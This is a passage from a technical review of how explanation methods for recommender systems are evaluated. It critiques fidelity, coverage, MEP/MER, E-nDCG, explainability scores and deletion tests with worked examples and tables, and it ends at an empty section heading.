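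There is some justification for ignoring the wrong predictions, because a website would show explanations only for the ten films it recommends, and users would never see the 42 films that the second proxy got wrong. Recall measures success if the aim is to have a rule ready for each recommendation. But it doesn't show that the proxy behaves like the black box, which is what people usually take "fidelity" to mean.

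Model Fidelity also leaves out the "if" part of each rule, which serves as the explanation, and compares only the "then" items. Replacing every "if" part with a random film from the user's history would not change the score. For example, a rule could say that the system recommends *Blade Runner* because the user liked *Paddington*, and the score would be the same as with the original explanation.

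### Another measure with the same name

Xu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Post-Hoc Causal Explanations for Recommendation*, also report "model fidelity", but define it as the share of recommendations for which a method finds any explanation, so "coverage" would be a clearer name. Their black boxes predict a user's next item from the last five. For each user, the method creates 500 slightly altered histories, runs them through the black box, and fits a model that estimates how strongly each past item contributes to each recommendation. It then lists the k strongest causes of the actual recommendation. The explanation is the highest-ranked cause that appears in the user's real history. If none of the k causes appears there, the recommendation has no explanation.

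They compared this method with association rules on MovieLens 100K and on Amazon purchases of office products. Each range in the last column covers three ways of filtering the rules.

| Data | Black box | Causal method, k = 1 | Causal method, k = 3 | Association rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | FPMC | 96.5% | 99.6% | 13.5–14.3% |
| MovieLens | GRU4Rec | 98.5% | 99.7% | 7.4–7.6% |
| MovieLens | Caser | 97.0% | 99.6% | 8.2–8.8% |
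| Amazon | FPMC | 95.1% | 99.8% | 12.0–12.6% |
| Amazon | GRU4Rec | 95.9% | 99.7% | 8.2–8.6% |
| Amazon | Caser | 96.0% | 99.7% | 8.9–9.3% |

The gap is very large, and much of it depends on the settings. On MovieLens, the association rules had to pass a threshold of 0.1, which for support means a rule must hold in at least a tenth of the histories. A lower threshold would admit more rules and explain more recommendations. For the causal method, raising k adds candidates and can only increase the score.

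Xu and colleagues describe a degenerate case of their own method, in which it creates only one altered history instead of 500, by replacing item B in the history A, B, C. If the recommendation changes, B becomes the explanation. If it stays the same, A or C becomes the explanation. Every recommendation gets an explanation, so coverage is 100% whatever the result of the single experiment. A method that always named the last item the user bought would reach the same coverage with even less computation.

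Xu and colleagues also tried to guard against empty explanations by checking whether the black box made the recommendation more often for histories that contained the supposed cause than for those that didn't. Between 90% and 99% of the explanations passed, which is stronger evidence for the method than its coverage. However, the check reused the altered histories from which the method had learned the causes, and it also gives 100% in the one-experiment case.

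Shmaryahu, Shani and Shapira use a rule that is intermediate between the two measures. They run several simple recommenders next to a complex one, and when a simple recommender agrees with the complex model on an item, they treat its explanation as applicable. This requires some agreement, unlike coverage in the sense of Xu and colleagues. But adding simple recommenders can't lower the share of recommendations with an applicable explanation, because each one is another chance for agreement. *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration* (2025) describes standard benchmarks for explanation fidelity in recommenders as significantly underexplored, which is unsurprising given how many versions are in use.

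### Shadow models and the mean absolute error

Datta, Kovaleva and colleagues (2017), in *Latent Factor Interpretations for Collaborative Filtering*, replaced only half of the black box. Their method keeps the user's embedding and predicts each number in the item's embedding from facts that people understand, such as genre, director and plot keywords:

$$\tilde{r}_{u}(a) = \sum_{j} p_{uj}\, f_j(a)$$

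Here *a* is the list of facts about a film, *f*ⱼ is a small model (linear or a tree) that predicts the film's *j*-th number, and *p* is the user's embedding as before. Datta and colleagues call the result a shadow model. They admit that it is more complex than the original, so instead of asking anyone to read it, they replace one fact at a time with a random value and report which facts change the predicted rating most.

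The study scored shadow models in two ways on MovieLens data with 20 million ratings. Both scores are mean absolute errors, one between the shadow model's ratings and the black box's ratings, and the other between the predicted and actual numbers in the item embeddings. The second can catch a mismatch that the first misses. For the user with embedding (1.2, 0.5) and the film with embedding (3, 1), the predicted rating was 4.1. A shadow model that guessed (2.5, 2.2) for the film would also return 4.1, so its rating error would be 0, but its average embedding error would be 0.85.

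In the experiments, one shadow model did best on both scores, but which model came second depended on the score. For linear shadow models, longer embeddings made the ratings agree less and the embeddings agree more. Datta and colleagues suspect that linear models have a consistent bias that adds up over the positions. The scale of the numbers could also contribute. Multiplying every item embedding by 10 and dividing every user embedding by 10 leaves all ratings unchanged but makes the item embedding error ten times as large. If the numbers in longer embeddings tend to be smaller, their errors will be smaller too, even if the shadow model matches them no better. Dividing each error by the spread of the numbers at that position would remove the effect of scale.

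### Matching outputs and matching reasons

The main objection to all these scores is that a proxy can give the same answers as the black box for different reasons. Imagine a black box that rejects every applicant from one postcode, and a proxy that rejects everyone who earns less than £20,000. If the low earners in the data are exactly the people in that postcode, the proxy's fidelity on that data is 1. A rejected applicant who relies on the proxy to learn what to change would conclude that they need a higher income, but the black box would keep rejecting them until they moved to another postcode. In *The FacT*, Tao, Jia and colleagues (2019) raise this objection to approximate explanations of matrix factorisation, which they say have no guarantee of fidelity. Xu and colleagues concede that explanations made after the fact may not reflect the mechanism that produced a recommendation.

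The best reply is that the example depends on a narrow set of inputs. Adding a low earner from another postcode to the test would expose the proxy. TREPAN generates such cases when it draws features separately, as does any method that deliberately alters inputs. If the proxy and the black box agreed on every possible input, they would also agree on what happens when any input changes, and in that sense they would produce their outputs for the same reasons. Such complete agreement is sometimes achievable. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports Vidal and Schiffer's result that any random forest or boosted set of trees can be converted into a single decision tree that returns the same output for every input.

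Two models can agree on every input and still use different internal steps, as the two cinema programs do when they calculate the same total in different ways. An engineer needs to know those steps to repair the black box, but an applicant can learn what would change a decision without them. A more serious difficulty is that a tree that matches the black box on every input may be too large to read, and deciding whether a given tree matches a set of trees in this way is NP-hard. Researchers therefore work with a small proxy and a finite test, and the reply is only as good as the range of inputs in that test.

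Datta and colleagues argue that their shadow model makes similar recommendations "for similar reasons", because it keeps the user's embedding and roughly reproduces the item's. They tested this by training a recommender on ratings from simulated users whose tastes they knew, explaining it through a shadow model, and scoring how well the explanations matched those tastes. With three types of user, the score was 0.75 for the true tastes, 0.51 for partly scrambled ones and 0 for random ones. With eight or ten types, it was only 0.22 to 0.40 for the true tastes and 0.19 to 0.30 for the partly scrambled ones. The explanations partly reflected users' tastes, but not well enough to distinguish them clearly from the partly scrambled versions. The recommender may be responsible for some of the error, since the method recovered the tastes perfectly when Datta and colleagues wrote them into the embeddings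 by hand.

Tao and colleagues avoid the problem by building the rules into the recommender. Their model uses two decision trees to group users and items by what reviews mention, such as burgers or cleanliness. Everyone in a group shares an embedding, so a user's path through the tree determines their embedding. On Amazon and Yelp reviews, the model recommended better than the other models they tested. But the recommendation still comes from multiplying two lists of unlabelled numbers, so the rules explain why a user has a particular embedding, but not why it matches a particular restaurant.

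How closely an explanation matches the complex model matters little to some readers. Shmaryahu and colleagues set out to explain why an item may suit the user, not how the latent variables produced the recommendation. "People who like the same films as you enjoyed this one" can be true and useful even if the black box used no data about those people. For a user deciding what to watch, the right test of that explanation is whether it leads to better choices. But someone auditing the recommender for bias needs to know what affects its output, and the explanation provides no evidence of that.

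## Scores that count how many recommendations can be explained

An explanation such as "8 of the 10 people whose taste is closest to yours have rated this film" can be true of a recommendation however it was produced. Some scores therefore count how many recommendations have an explanation of this kind, without examining how the recommender works. *Explainable Matrix Factorization for Collaborative Filtering* (Abdollahi and Nasraoui, 2016) introduced two such scores, Mean Explainability Precision (MEP) and Mean Explainability Recall (MER). It also introduced Explainable Matrix Factorisation (EMF), a recommender that learns to favour explainable items.

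### The explainability matrix

Both scores and the recommender use an explainability matrix, a table that says how explainable each item is to each user. To fill in the cell for user *u* and item *i*, one counts how many of *u*'s *k* neighbours have rated the item. If that count is *n*, the cell is

$$W_{ui} = \begin{cases} n/k & \text{if } n/k > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The researcher chooses the threshold θ. Suppose 3 of a user's 10 neighbours have rated a film. The cell contains 0.3 if θ is 0, but 0 if θ is 0.3, because the share must exceed the threshold. An item counts as explainable to the user if its cell is above 0.

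The matrix depends on the ratings, the similarity measure, and the values of *k* and θ. It does not depend on the recommender, so one can compute it before training any model. It counts low ratings as well as high ones, so if all ten neighbours gave a film one star, the film's cell contains 1, the highest possible value.

Abdollahi and Nasraoui (2017), in *Using Explainability for Constrained Matrix Factorization*, replaced the share with the neighbours' expected rating, counting a neighbour who has not rated the film as 0. With ten neighbours, a film gets a score of 1 out of 5 if all ten give it one star, or if two give it five stars and the other eight haven't rated it. The score therefore can't distinguish a film that every neighbour disliked from one that only a few saw but loved.

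### The added loss term

Training a matrix factorisation model means finding the embeddings that minimise a loss, a number that is large when predictions are poor. EMF adds a third term to the usual two:

$$J = \sum_{(u,i)\in R} \left[ (r_{ui} - p_u \cdot q_i)^2 + \frac{\beta}{2}\left(\|p_u\|^2 + \|q_i\|^2\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|p_u - q_i\|^2\, W_{ui} \right]$$

The first term is the squared error of the predicted rating. The second keeps the learned numbers small. The third is the squared distance between the user's embedding and the item's, multiplied by the item's explainability. λ sets the weight of this third term.

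The squared distance between the user's embedding (1.2, 0.5) and the film's embedding (3, 1) is 3.49. If 8 of the user's 10 neighbours have rated the film and λ is 0.1, the third term adds 0.14 to the loss. The term adds nothing if no neighbour has rated the film. Training can reduce the term by moving the two embeddings closer together. For embeddings of fixed length, this raises the predicted rating and moves the film up the list.

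But the lengths are not fixed. If the film moved to (1.2, 0.5), the distance would be 0 and the predicted rating would fall from 4.1 to 1.7. The first term limits this movement by penalising predictions that differ from the known rating. The sum covers only known ratings, so the third term directly affects only films the user has already rated. It affects new recommendations indirectly, through the embeddings they share with those ratings.

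### Precision and recall

Let *L* be the list of items recommended to a user and *E* the set of items that count as explainable to that user. MEP is the share of the list that is explainable, and MER is the share of the explainable items that are on the list, both averaged over users:

$$MEP = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u}\frac{|E_u \cap L_u|}{|L_u|} \qquad MER = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u}\frac{|E_u \cap L_u|}{|E_u|}$$

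The survey *Explainable Recommendation* by Zhang and Chen (2018) presents Model Fidelity as a generalisation of this idea.

The two fractions have the same numerator, so a user's recall is their precision multiplied by |*L*|/|*E*|. For a given matrix and list length, recall therefore adds no information about a single user beyond precision. It only gives users with few explainable items more weight in the average. A user with 500 explainable films and ten recommendations can't have a recall above 0.02. If a stricter threshold leaves 20 explainable films, the maximum rises to 0.5. Recommending the whole catalogue gives a recall of 1 to every user with at least one explainable item, and the formula divides by zero for a user with none.

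Abdollahi and Nasraoui tested EMF on MovieLens 100K, which has 943 users and 1,682 films. They used ten neighbours and set θ to 0, so a rating from any one neighbour made a film explainable. EMF scored higher on MEP and MER than five other methods, one of which recommended the most popular films to everyone.

A more direct test of the added term is to set λ to 0, which leaves ordinary matrix factorisation. That model had an MEP of 0.9932, while Abdollahi and Nasraoui obtained 0.9964 with λ at 0.05. If each list contained ten films, the added term reduced the number of recommendations without an explanation from about 64 to about 34 out of 9,430. The ordinary model was nearly perfect by this measure even though its typical rating error was 1.38 stars, compared with 0.87 for Lalor and Guo's user-item bias method on a different split of the same dataset.

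### One threshold, two rankings

The threshold can decide which of two recommenders looks more explainable. Suppose each user has ten neighbours and gets ten recommendations. Recommender A suggests only films that exactly two neighbours have rated. Recommender B suggests five films that eight neighbours have rated and five that none have. If a film counts as explainable when at least one neighbour has rated it, A scores 100% and B scores 50%. Raising the minimum to five neighbours drops A to zero and leaves B at 50%.

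| | Recommender A | Recommender B |
|---|---|---|
| MEP at θ = 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| MEP at θ = 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average share of neighbours | 0.2 | 0.4 |

A is better for a website that needs some explanation next to every film. If two neighbours out of ten are too few to convince anyone, B is better. MEP treats all items above the threshold alike, so it doesn't distinguish two neighbours from eight. Damak, Khenissi and Nasraoui (2021), in *Debiased Explainable Pairwise Ranking from Implicit Feedback*, therefore proposed a weighted version, WMEP, in which more explainable items count for more. The last row of the table applies the same idea without a threshold, and B scores higher.

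The recoXplainer library uses a different threshold, a minimum rating set by the library's user. Its matrix adds up the neighbours' ratings of a film, leaving out any below this minimum. Coba and colleagues set the minimum to 0 on MovieLens 100K, so every rating counts, and report that MEP would then always equal 1. They warn that MEP is very sensitive to the definition of interpretability and that a poorly chosen definition can produce misleading results.

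Three published scores for ordinary matrix factorisation on this dataset show how much the result depends on the rule. *Cosine-based explainable matrix factorization for collaborative filtering recommendation* (Sagheb Haghighi, 2021) reports two of them, and *Personalised Novel and Explainable Matrix Factorization* (Coba, Symeonidis and Zanker, 2019) reports the third.

| Study | A film is explainable if | MEP |
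|---|---|---|
| Abdollahi and Nasraoui (2016) | at least one of 10 neighbours rated it | 0.993 |
| Coba, Symeonidis and Zanker | at least one of 10 neighbours rated it positively | 0.803 |
| Sagheb Haghighi | the neighbours' expected rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above 0.1 | 0.771 |
| Sagheb Haghighi | the same expected rating is above 0.4 | 0.235 |

The three studies also trained their models differently, and Coba, Symeonidis and Zanker chose neighbours by a different measure of similarity. Only the last two rows show the effect of the threshold alone. Sagheb Haghighi compared four models in all, and raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.4 lowered each model's score by about 0.53 without changing their ranking. The best and worst models differed by 0.02 at the lower threshold and 0.03 at the higher one.

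An example list in the dissertation shows what kind of recommendation counts as explainable when the threshold is low. It comes from CEMF, a variant of EMF that aligns the directions of the two embeddings instead of reducing the distance between them.

| Film recommended to sample user A | Explainability score |
|---|---|
| *Pollyanna* | 0.075 |
| *The Killer* | 0.200 |
| *Sabrina* | 0.345 |
| *Halloween: The Curse of Michael Myers* | 0.085 |
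| *Pump Up the Volume* | 0.405 |

The share of explainable films on this list falls from 1 at a threshold of 0 to 0.6 at 0.1 and 0.2 at 0.4. The explanation for *Pollyanna*, the top recommendation, is "6% of users who share your interests liked this movie". At a threshold of 0, this explanation counts as much as any other, though most people would take it as a reason not to watch the film.

Ordinary matrix factorisation also recommended *The Killer*, *Sabrina* and *Halloween* to the same user. Sagheb Haghighi writes that this model has no explanations, but the same statements about neighbours are true of these films, so the model can have an MEP of 0.77. MEP measures whether other people's ratings could support a recommendation, not whether the model made the recommendation because of those ratings.

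### More neighbours and more popular films

At a threshold of 0, a film needs a single rating from any neighbour. If each neighbour has rated it with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that it counts as explainable is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

| Chance that a neighbour has rated the film | 10 neighbours | 50 neighbours | 100 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 6.3%, the average on MovieLens 100K | 48% | 96% | 99.9% |
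| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A researcher can therefore raise MEP by enlarging the neighbourhood, without changing the recommender. In *An Explainable Autoencoder For Collaborative Filtering Recommendation*, Sagheb Haghighi, Seton and Nasraoui (2020) found that more neighbours raised the MEP of two neural networks on MovieLens 100K, and that a higher threshold lowered it. If the neighbourhood includes all the other users, every film that at least one of them has rated is explainable.

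With ten neighbours, the formula gives an expected MEP of 0.9932 if each neighbour has a 39% chance of having rated each recommended film, about six times the dataset's average. Some excess is natural because neighbours share a user's taste, but recommending widely seen films would produce it too.

When the threshold is above 0, adding neighbours doesn't always make more films explainable. At θ = 0.3, a film that each neighbour has rated with probability 20% counts as explainable 12% of the time with ten neighbours and 3% of the time with fifty. At a probability of 40%, the figures are 62% and 90%. In a larger neighbourhood, the observed share is usually closer to the underlying probability, so films with probabilities below the threshold tend to drop out and those above it tend to stay in. Reporting results for several values of *k* is a simple precaution. *Explanations for Temporal Recommendations*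 (2018) does this for Netflix data, and its preferred model had the best explainability at every neighbourhood size tested.

#### Popularity bias

A recommender can score a perfect MEP at θ = 0 without predicting anything, by picking films at random from those that at least one neighbour has rated. Choosing widely seen films scores almost as high without looking up the neighbours, so MEP rewards recommending films the user has probably already heard of.

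The experiments by Coba, Symeonidis and Zanker fit this account. They changed EMF to use Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between two embeddings without squaring them. On MovieLens 100K, this version's MEP was 98.5%, compared with 80.3% for ordinary matrix factorisation. Its precision, the share of recommendations that users turned out to want, rose from 11.0% to 14.3%, but its novelty score fell from 10.4% to 5.8%. Coba and colleagues suggest that recommending popular films is probably a major reason for the gain in accuracy.

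Their original aim was to balance explainability with novelty, but one of their models was designed only for novelty and took no account of explainability. It still had a higher MEP than standard EMF, which is designed for explainability, scoring 89.5% against 83.2% on MovieLens 100K and 95.9% against 93.7% on MovieLens 1M. They define novelty by how far a film's genres differ from those the user has watched, so a novel film can still be one that many neighbours have rated.

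Sagheb Haghighi traces part of EMF's bias to its distance term. Popular films tend to have longer embeddings, and for a given distance from the user, a longer embedding means a higher predicted rating. CEMF compares only the directions of embeddings, which removes this advantage for films that are not explainable. Its top-ten lists contained significantly more unpopular films than EMF's, but not significantly more than those of ordinary matrix factorisation.

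Item-based explanations, of the form "because you liked these similar films", may behave differently. Damak and colleagues define an item's explainability as the share of its most similar items that the user has interacted with. An obscure film can score 1 by this rule if the user has seen all the films most like it. During training, their model compares a film the user chose with one the user did not, and gives the comparison this weight:

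$$E_{\text{chosen}} \times (1 - E_{\text{other}})$$

If the chosen film has an explainability of 0.8 and the other 0.1, the weight is 0.72. If the chosen film has an explainability of 0, the weight is 0, and the model learns nothing from that choice. Damak and colleagues consider this desirable because the preference is not explainable. They also show that weighting by explainability adds exposure bias, the error of treating films a user never came across as films the user rejected, and they propose a correction. Yet they found that neighbourhood explanations also reduced popularity bias in their models, so not every score built on neighbours has the bias found in EMF.

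### Each definition has its own winner

EMF learns from the matrix that later scores it, so a good score on that matrix partly shows that training worked. Scoring the same models with a different matrix is more informative. In *Enhancing Explainable Matrix Factorization with Tags for Multi-Style Explanations*, Seton, Sagheb Haghighi and colleagues (2023) did this with three definitions, using data from 264 users and 1,239 films.

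| An item is explainable if | Highest MEP | Matrix that model learned from |
|---|---|---|
| enough similar users have rated it | RelTag | Similar users |
| the user has rated enough similar items | PrefTag | Similar items |
| its tags, such as "comedy", match the user's preferences | EMF with similar users | Similar users |

In the first two rows, the highest-scoring model was trained on the same definition used to score it. RelTag and PrefTag also used tags in training, which may have helped, since each beat the version of EMF that used the same matrix. In the third row, where scores are based on the tag matrix, the model trained directly on that matrix did not score highest, so training on a definition does not guarantee the top score.

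MEP and MER also gave different rankings on the tag matrix. EMF with similar users had the highest MEP, but RelTag had a higher MER at low thresholds. The rankings can differ only because MER gives more weight to users with few explainable films, so RelTag must have done relatively well for those users. Seton and colleagues conclude that adding tags improves explainability under most of the definitions, but acknowledge that the answer can vary with the metric's style of explanation.

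### Taking rank and strength into account

MEP is the same whether the explainable films are at the top of the list or the bottom. Coba, Symeonidis and Zanker object to this and to the equal treatment of strong and weak explanations. Their replacement, E-nDCG, adapts a standard measure of ranking quality. For a list of *n* films,

$$\text{E-nDCG} = \frac{E_1 + \sum_{j=2}^{n} E_j/\log_2 j}{E_{\max}\left(1 + \sum_{j=2}^{n} 1/\log_2 j\right)}$$

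Here *E*ⱼ is the sum of the neighbours' positive ratings for the film in position *j*, and *E*max is what that sum would be if every neighbour gave the film the highest rating. The logarithm makes lower positions count less, although the first two count equally because log₂ 2 is 1. The tenth counts about a third as much as the first.

If every neighbour who rated a film gave it five stars, recommender A scores 0.20 whatever the order of its list, while recommender B scores 0.54 with its five explainable films at the top and 0.26 with them at the bottom. B's MEP at θ = 0 is 0.5 in both cases.

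The new score can change how models rank. On MovieLens 1M, the model designed only for novelty had a higher MEP than ordinary matrix factorisation but a lower E-nDCG.

| Model on MovieLens 1M | MEP | E-nDCG |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matrix factorisation | 93.6% | 48.4% |
| Novelty only | 95.9% | 41.6% |
| Standard EMF | 93.7% | 48.2% |
| EMF with Manhattan distance | 99.8% | 58.7% |

More of the novelty model's films had some support from neighbours, but the support was weaker or the films ranked lower in the list. On MovieLens 100K, the novelty model did better than ordinary matrix factorisation on both scores.

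E-nDCG also removes most of the benefit of a larger neighbourhood. Doubling the number of neighbours doubles *E*max, so the score rises only if the additional neighbours like the films more than the first ones did. Popular films still have an advantage, because a film that most people have seen and rated highly will have a high *E* for almost everyone.

Sagheb Haghighi objects instead that MEP ignores whether the user would like the film. The dissertation's alternative, MEP-TR, counts an explainable recommendation only if the film is also among the user's true top-ranked films in the test data. At a threshold of 0.1, this lowered the score for ordinary matrix factorisation from 0.77 to 0.66. MEP-TR mixes accuracy into the score, as Margot's weighted sum did, so a low value could mean either that the films lacked explanations or that the user didn't want the films.

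### What users respond to

Two user studies offer evidence on which of these definitions is best. Abdollahi and Nasraoui (2017) showed people film recommendations with explanations whose expected-rating score was low (below 2), medium or high (4 and above). The groups differed significantly in their answers to five questions, such as whether the explanation helped them understand why the system recommended the film. According to Sagheb Haghighi, people in the high group were the most satisfied.

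This supports the expected rating as a measure of strength but gives little support for counting at a threshold of 0. A score of 4 requires ratings of the film from at least eight of the ten neighbours. At a threshold of 0, a single one-star rating is enough, since it gives a score of 0.1. Also, one of the five questions was whether the person would watch the film, which has more to do with persuasion than understanding.

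Coba, Symeonidis and Zanker asked 73 people to choose repeatedly among three films that differed only in their rating summaries. The average rating was 2.9, 3.3 or 3.6 stars, and the number of ratings was 290, 560 or 2,970. Raising the average from 2.9 to 3.6 stars multiplied the odds of choosing a film by about 16, while raising the number of ratings from 290 to 2,970 multiplied them by only 1.7. An increase from 290 to 560 ratings had no significant effect.

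People therefore paid far more attention to how much others liked a film than to how many had rated it. The original explainability matrix uses only the number of raters. The sum in E-nDCG uses both, but it can still give a film with many middling ratings a higher score than one with fewer high ratings. Ten neighbours who each give three stars add up to 30, if three stars counts as positive, while five who each give five stars add up to 25. The study used hundreds or thousands of ratings, so it doesn't show how people would weigh numbers as small as these. It also measured choices, and a summary that makes someone choose a film may not help them understand the recommender.

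### The Explainability Score

Coba and colleagues added another score to recoXplainer for explanations based on the user's own history. In one of their examples, the system recommends *While You Were Sleeping* because the user liked *Free Willy*, *Sleepless in Seattle* and *Welcome to the Dollhouse*. To find such films, they sort the black box's item embeddings into clusters of similar items. The Explainability Score of a recommended item is the share of the user's history that falls in the item's cluster:

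$$Expl_{ui} = \frac{|I_u \cap K|}{|I_u|}$$

*I*ᵤ is the set of items the user has interacted with, and *K* is the cluster that contains item *i*. If a user has seen 60 films and 15 of them are in the recommended film's cluster, the score is 0.25. A list's score is the average of its items' scores.

If a single cluster contains everything, every recommendation shares a cluster with the user's whole history and scores 1, but the only explanation is that the user has watched films. More generally, merging two clusters can never lower the score.

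Dividing by the length of the user's history also lowers the score for people with broad tastes. Someone who has seen 600 films, 60 of them in the relevant cluster, scores 0.1, while someone who has seen five films, three of them in the cluster, scores 0.6. The first person has seen far more films that could be used in an explanation, and the example above needed only three.

#### Fewer clusters, higher scores

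Coba and colleagues computed the score for four black boxes, three based on matrix factorisation (ALS, BPR and GMF) and one neural network (MLP). They used two MovieLens datasets and Ciao-DVD, a set of film ratings from a shopping website. For each black box, they used a statistical criterion to choose between 1 and 500 clusters, so the degenerate case was among the candidates.

They also tried two other ways of choosing the set *K*: taking the items whose embeddings were most similar to the recommended item's, and taking items from association rules.

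| Dataset | Black box | Clusters | Score with clusters | Score with most similar items | Score with association rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | ALS | 72 | 0.113 | 0.081 | 0.014 |
| MovieLens 1M | BPR | 55 | 0.139 | 0.098 | 0.019 |
| MovieLens 1M | GMF | 53 | 0.157 | 0.121 | 0.021 |
| MovieLens 1M | MLP | 15 | 0.330 | 0.218 | 0.051 |
| MovieLens 100K | ALS | 36 | 0.214 | 0.152 | 0.024 |
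| MovieLens 100K | BPR | 26 | 0.221 | 0.133 | 0.025 |
| MovieLens 100K | GMF | 6 | 0.542 | 0.430 | 0.057 |
| MovieLens 100K | MLP | 22 | 0.332 | 0.160 | 0.023 |
| Ciao-DVD | ALS | 432 | 0.069 | 0.052 | 0.040 |
| Ciao-DVD | BPR | 169 | 0.128 | 0.064 | 0.029 |
| Ciao-DVD | GMF | 52 | 0.284 | 0.103 | 0.025 |
| Ciao-DVD | MLP | 70 | 0.257 | 0.051 | 0.032 |

On each dataset, the fewer clusters a black box has, the higher its score with clusters. The scores may therefore reflect cluster size more than anything about the black boxes.

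A rough correction is to compare each score with what chance would give. If all clusters were the same size and had nothing to do with taste, a black box with *c* clusters would score 1/*c*. Multiplying the score by *c* shows how many times better than chance it is. Another reasonable correction subtracts 1/*c* from the score and divides the result by the most it could be, 1 − 1/*c*. The two disagree on Ciao-DVD:

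| Black box | Clusters | Published score | Multiple of chance | Share of the possible gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMF | 52 | 0.284 | 14.8 | 0.27 |
| MLP | 70 | 0.257 | 18.0 | 0.25 |
| BPR | 169 | 0.128 | 21.6 | 0.12 |
| ALS | 432 | 0.069 | 29.8 | 0.07 |

The multiple of chance exactly reverses the published order, while the share of the possible gain preserves it. The multiple of chance moves GMF from first place to last on MovieLens 100K, and MLP from first to last on MovieLens 1M. But it favours black boxes with many clusters, since one with six clusters can score at most six times chance. Neither correction is enough to determine which black box is the most explainable. Real clusters also differ in size, so a better baseline would shuffle the films among the existing clusters, keep the cluster sizes fixed and recompute the score.

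#### Sets of different sizes

Clusters scored higher than the most similar items in all twelve comparisons. Coba and colleagues suggest that clustering may capture users' hidden patterns of behaviour and so group their interactions more consistently. The scores support this explanation only if the two methods used sets of equal size, because a larger set includes more of any user's history.

The sets were not equal in size. Coba and colleagues set the number of similar items to the highest average number of a user's interactions per cluster. This number includes only films that users had watched, while a cluster also contains films they had not watched. The difference can be seen on MovieLens 100K by dividing the number of films by the number of clusters, which gives the average cluster size.

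| Black box | Average films per cluster | Similar films used | Multiple of chance, clusters | Multiple of chance, similar films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALS | 47 | 33 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| BPR | 65 | 33 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| GMF | 280 | 123 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| MLP | 76 | 35 | 7.3 | 7.6 |

Across all three datasets, the average cluster was 1.4 to 8.5 times as large as the set of similar items. When the scores are adjusted for size, the similar items score higher in all twelve comparisons. This comparison is also unfair, because a smaller set contains only the closest matches and should hold more of the user's history per film. A fair test would give the similar-items method the same number of films as the recommended film's cluster contains.

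For association rules, Coba and colleagues say that the set *K* contains the rules' "then" items, which they had restricted to films the user had not seen. None of these films can be in the user's history, so the score should always be 0. The published scores are small but positive, so the actual calculation must have differed from the description.

#### Changing the denominator

Damak and colleagues' item-based score counts the same overlap between a user's history and a set of similar items, but divides by the size of the set instead of the length of the history. For a user who has seen 60 films, the two scores can rank the same pair of recommendations in opposite orders:

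| Recommended film | Films in its set | Of those, seen by the user | Explainability Score | Damak and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 280 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Second | 20 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

Dividing by the size of the set removes the reward for one giant cluster. If the set were the whole MovieLens 100K catalogue, this user would score 60/1,682, or 0.04. However, the division also rewards the opposite extreme, since a set containing only one film that the user has seen scores 1. Damak and colleagues avoid comparing sets of different sizes by using the same number of similar items for every film, though the researcher still has to choose that number.

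## Scores that test the explanations of single recommendations

A recommended film raises the Explainability Score if it shares a cluster with films from the user's history, even if the recommender did not use those films. A deletion test is a way to test whether the recommender used them. The researcher hides the films named in an explanation, runs the recommender again and checks how the recommendation changes. If "because you liked *Free Willy*" is accurate, the recommendation should weaken when *Free Willy* is hidden.

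### A deletion test on five films

The usual test has five steps:

1. Use the explanation method to give every item in the user's history an importance score for one recommendation.
2. Sort the items by that score, highest first.
3. Remove items from the top of the list, a few at a time, and run the recommender again after each removal without retraining it.
4. After each removal, record the predicted score of the recommended item, or whether the item is still in the top-n list.
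5. Average the recorded values. Researchers call this average the area under the curve (AUC), because it approximates the area under a graph of the values against the share of the history removed.

A low average is good, since removing the films that matter should hurt the recommendation quickly. In two variants, a high average is good instead. One removes the least important items first, and the other, a keep test, starts from an empty history and adds the most important items first.

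An invented recommender gives the film *Gravity* a score of 0.30 for everyone, then adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each film the user has watched. One user has watched *Alien* (+0.40), *Apollo 13* (+0.20), *Contact* (+0.10), *Casablanca* (0) and *The Notebook* (−0.20), so *Gravity* scores 0.80 for that user. Suppose an explanation method ranks the five films in that order.

| Test | Score of *Gravity* after each of the five steps | Average | Average as a share of 0.80 |
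|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the most important first | 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10, 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.275 |
| Remove the least important first | 1.00, 1.00, 0.90, 0.70, 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.975 |
| Keep the most important first | 0.70, 0.90, 1.00, 1.00, 0.80 | 0.88 | 1.10 |

No other ranking gets an average below 0.22 in the first test. A method that ranked the films backwards would get 0.78.

### What replaces a hidden film

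In the table, hiding a film means replacing its 1 in the user's history with a 0, as if the user had never watched it. Other options are to replace the 1 with the mean, which is the share of all users who have watched the film, or with a value drawn at random from other users' histories. Porcedda used random values in his MERLOT test. Suppose half of all users have watched *Alien*, and *Gravity* makes the top-n list if it scores at least 0.50.

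| Replacement for *Alien* | Score of *Gravity* | How often *Gravity* stays on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | Never |
| The mean, 0.5 | 0.60 | Always |
| 0 or 1 at random | 0.40 or 0.80, on average 0.60 | Half the time |

The explanation "because you watched *Alien*" can pass the test completely, fail it completely or score in between for the same recommender, depending on which of the three values the test uses. The mean is the hardest of the three to defend here, because a film is either in a person's viewing history or not, and a value in between matches no real history.

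Zeros do at least occur in the training data, but a history stripped of most of its films may be unlike anything there. The recommendation may then fall because the history is unusual, not because the missing films mattered. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2026) calls this shift a major concern for tests that alter inputs without retraining the model. Yao, Wang and Li (2022), in *Counterfactually Evaluating Explanations in Recommender Systems*, avoid it by deleting the items named in the explanation from the training data, retraining the recommender and checking whether it still makes the recommendation. This requires training a new model for every explanation. It also measures a different effect, because the deleted films can no longer influence what the recommender learns.

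### Three faults and four new formulas

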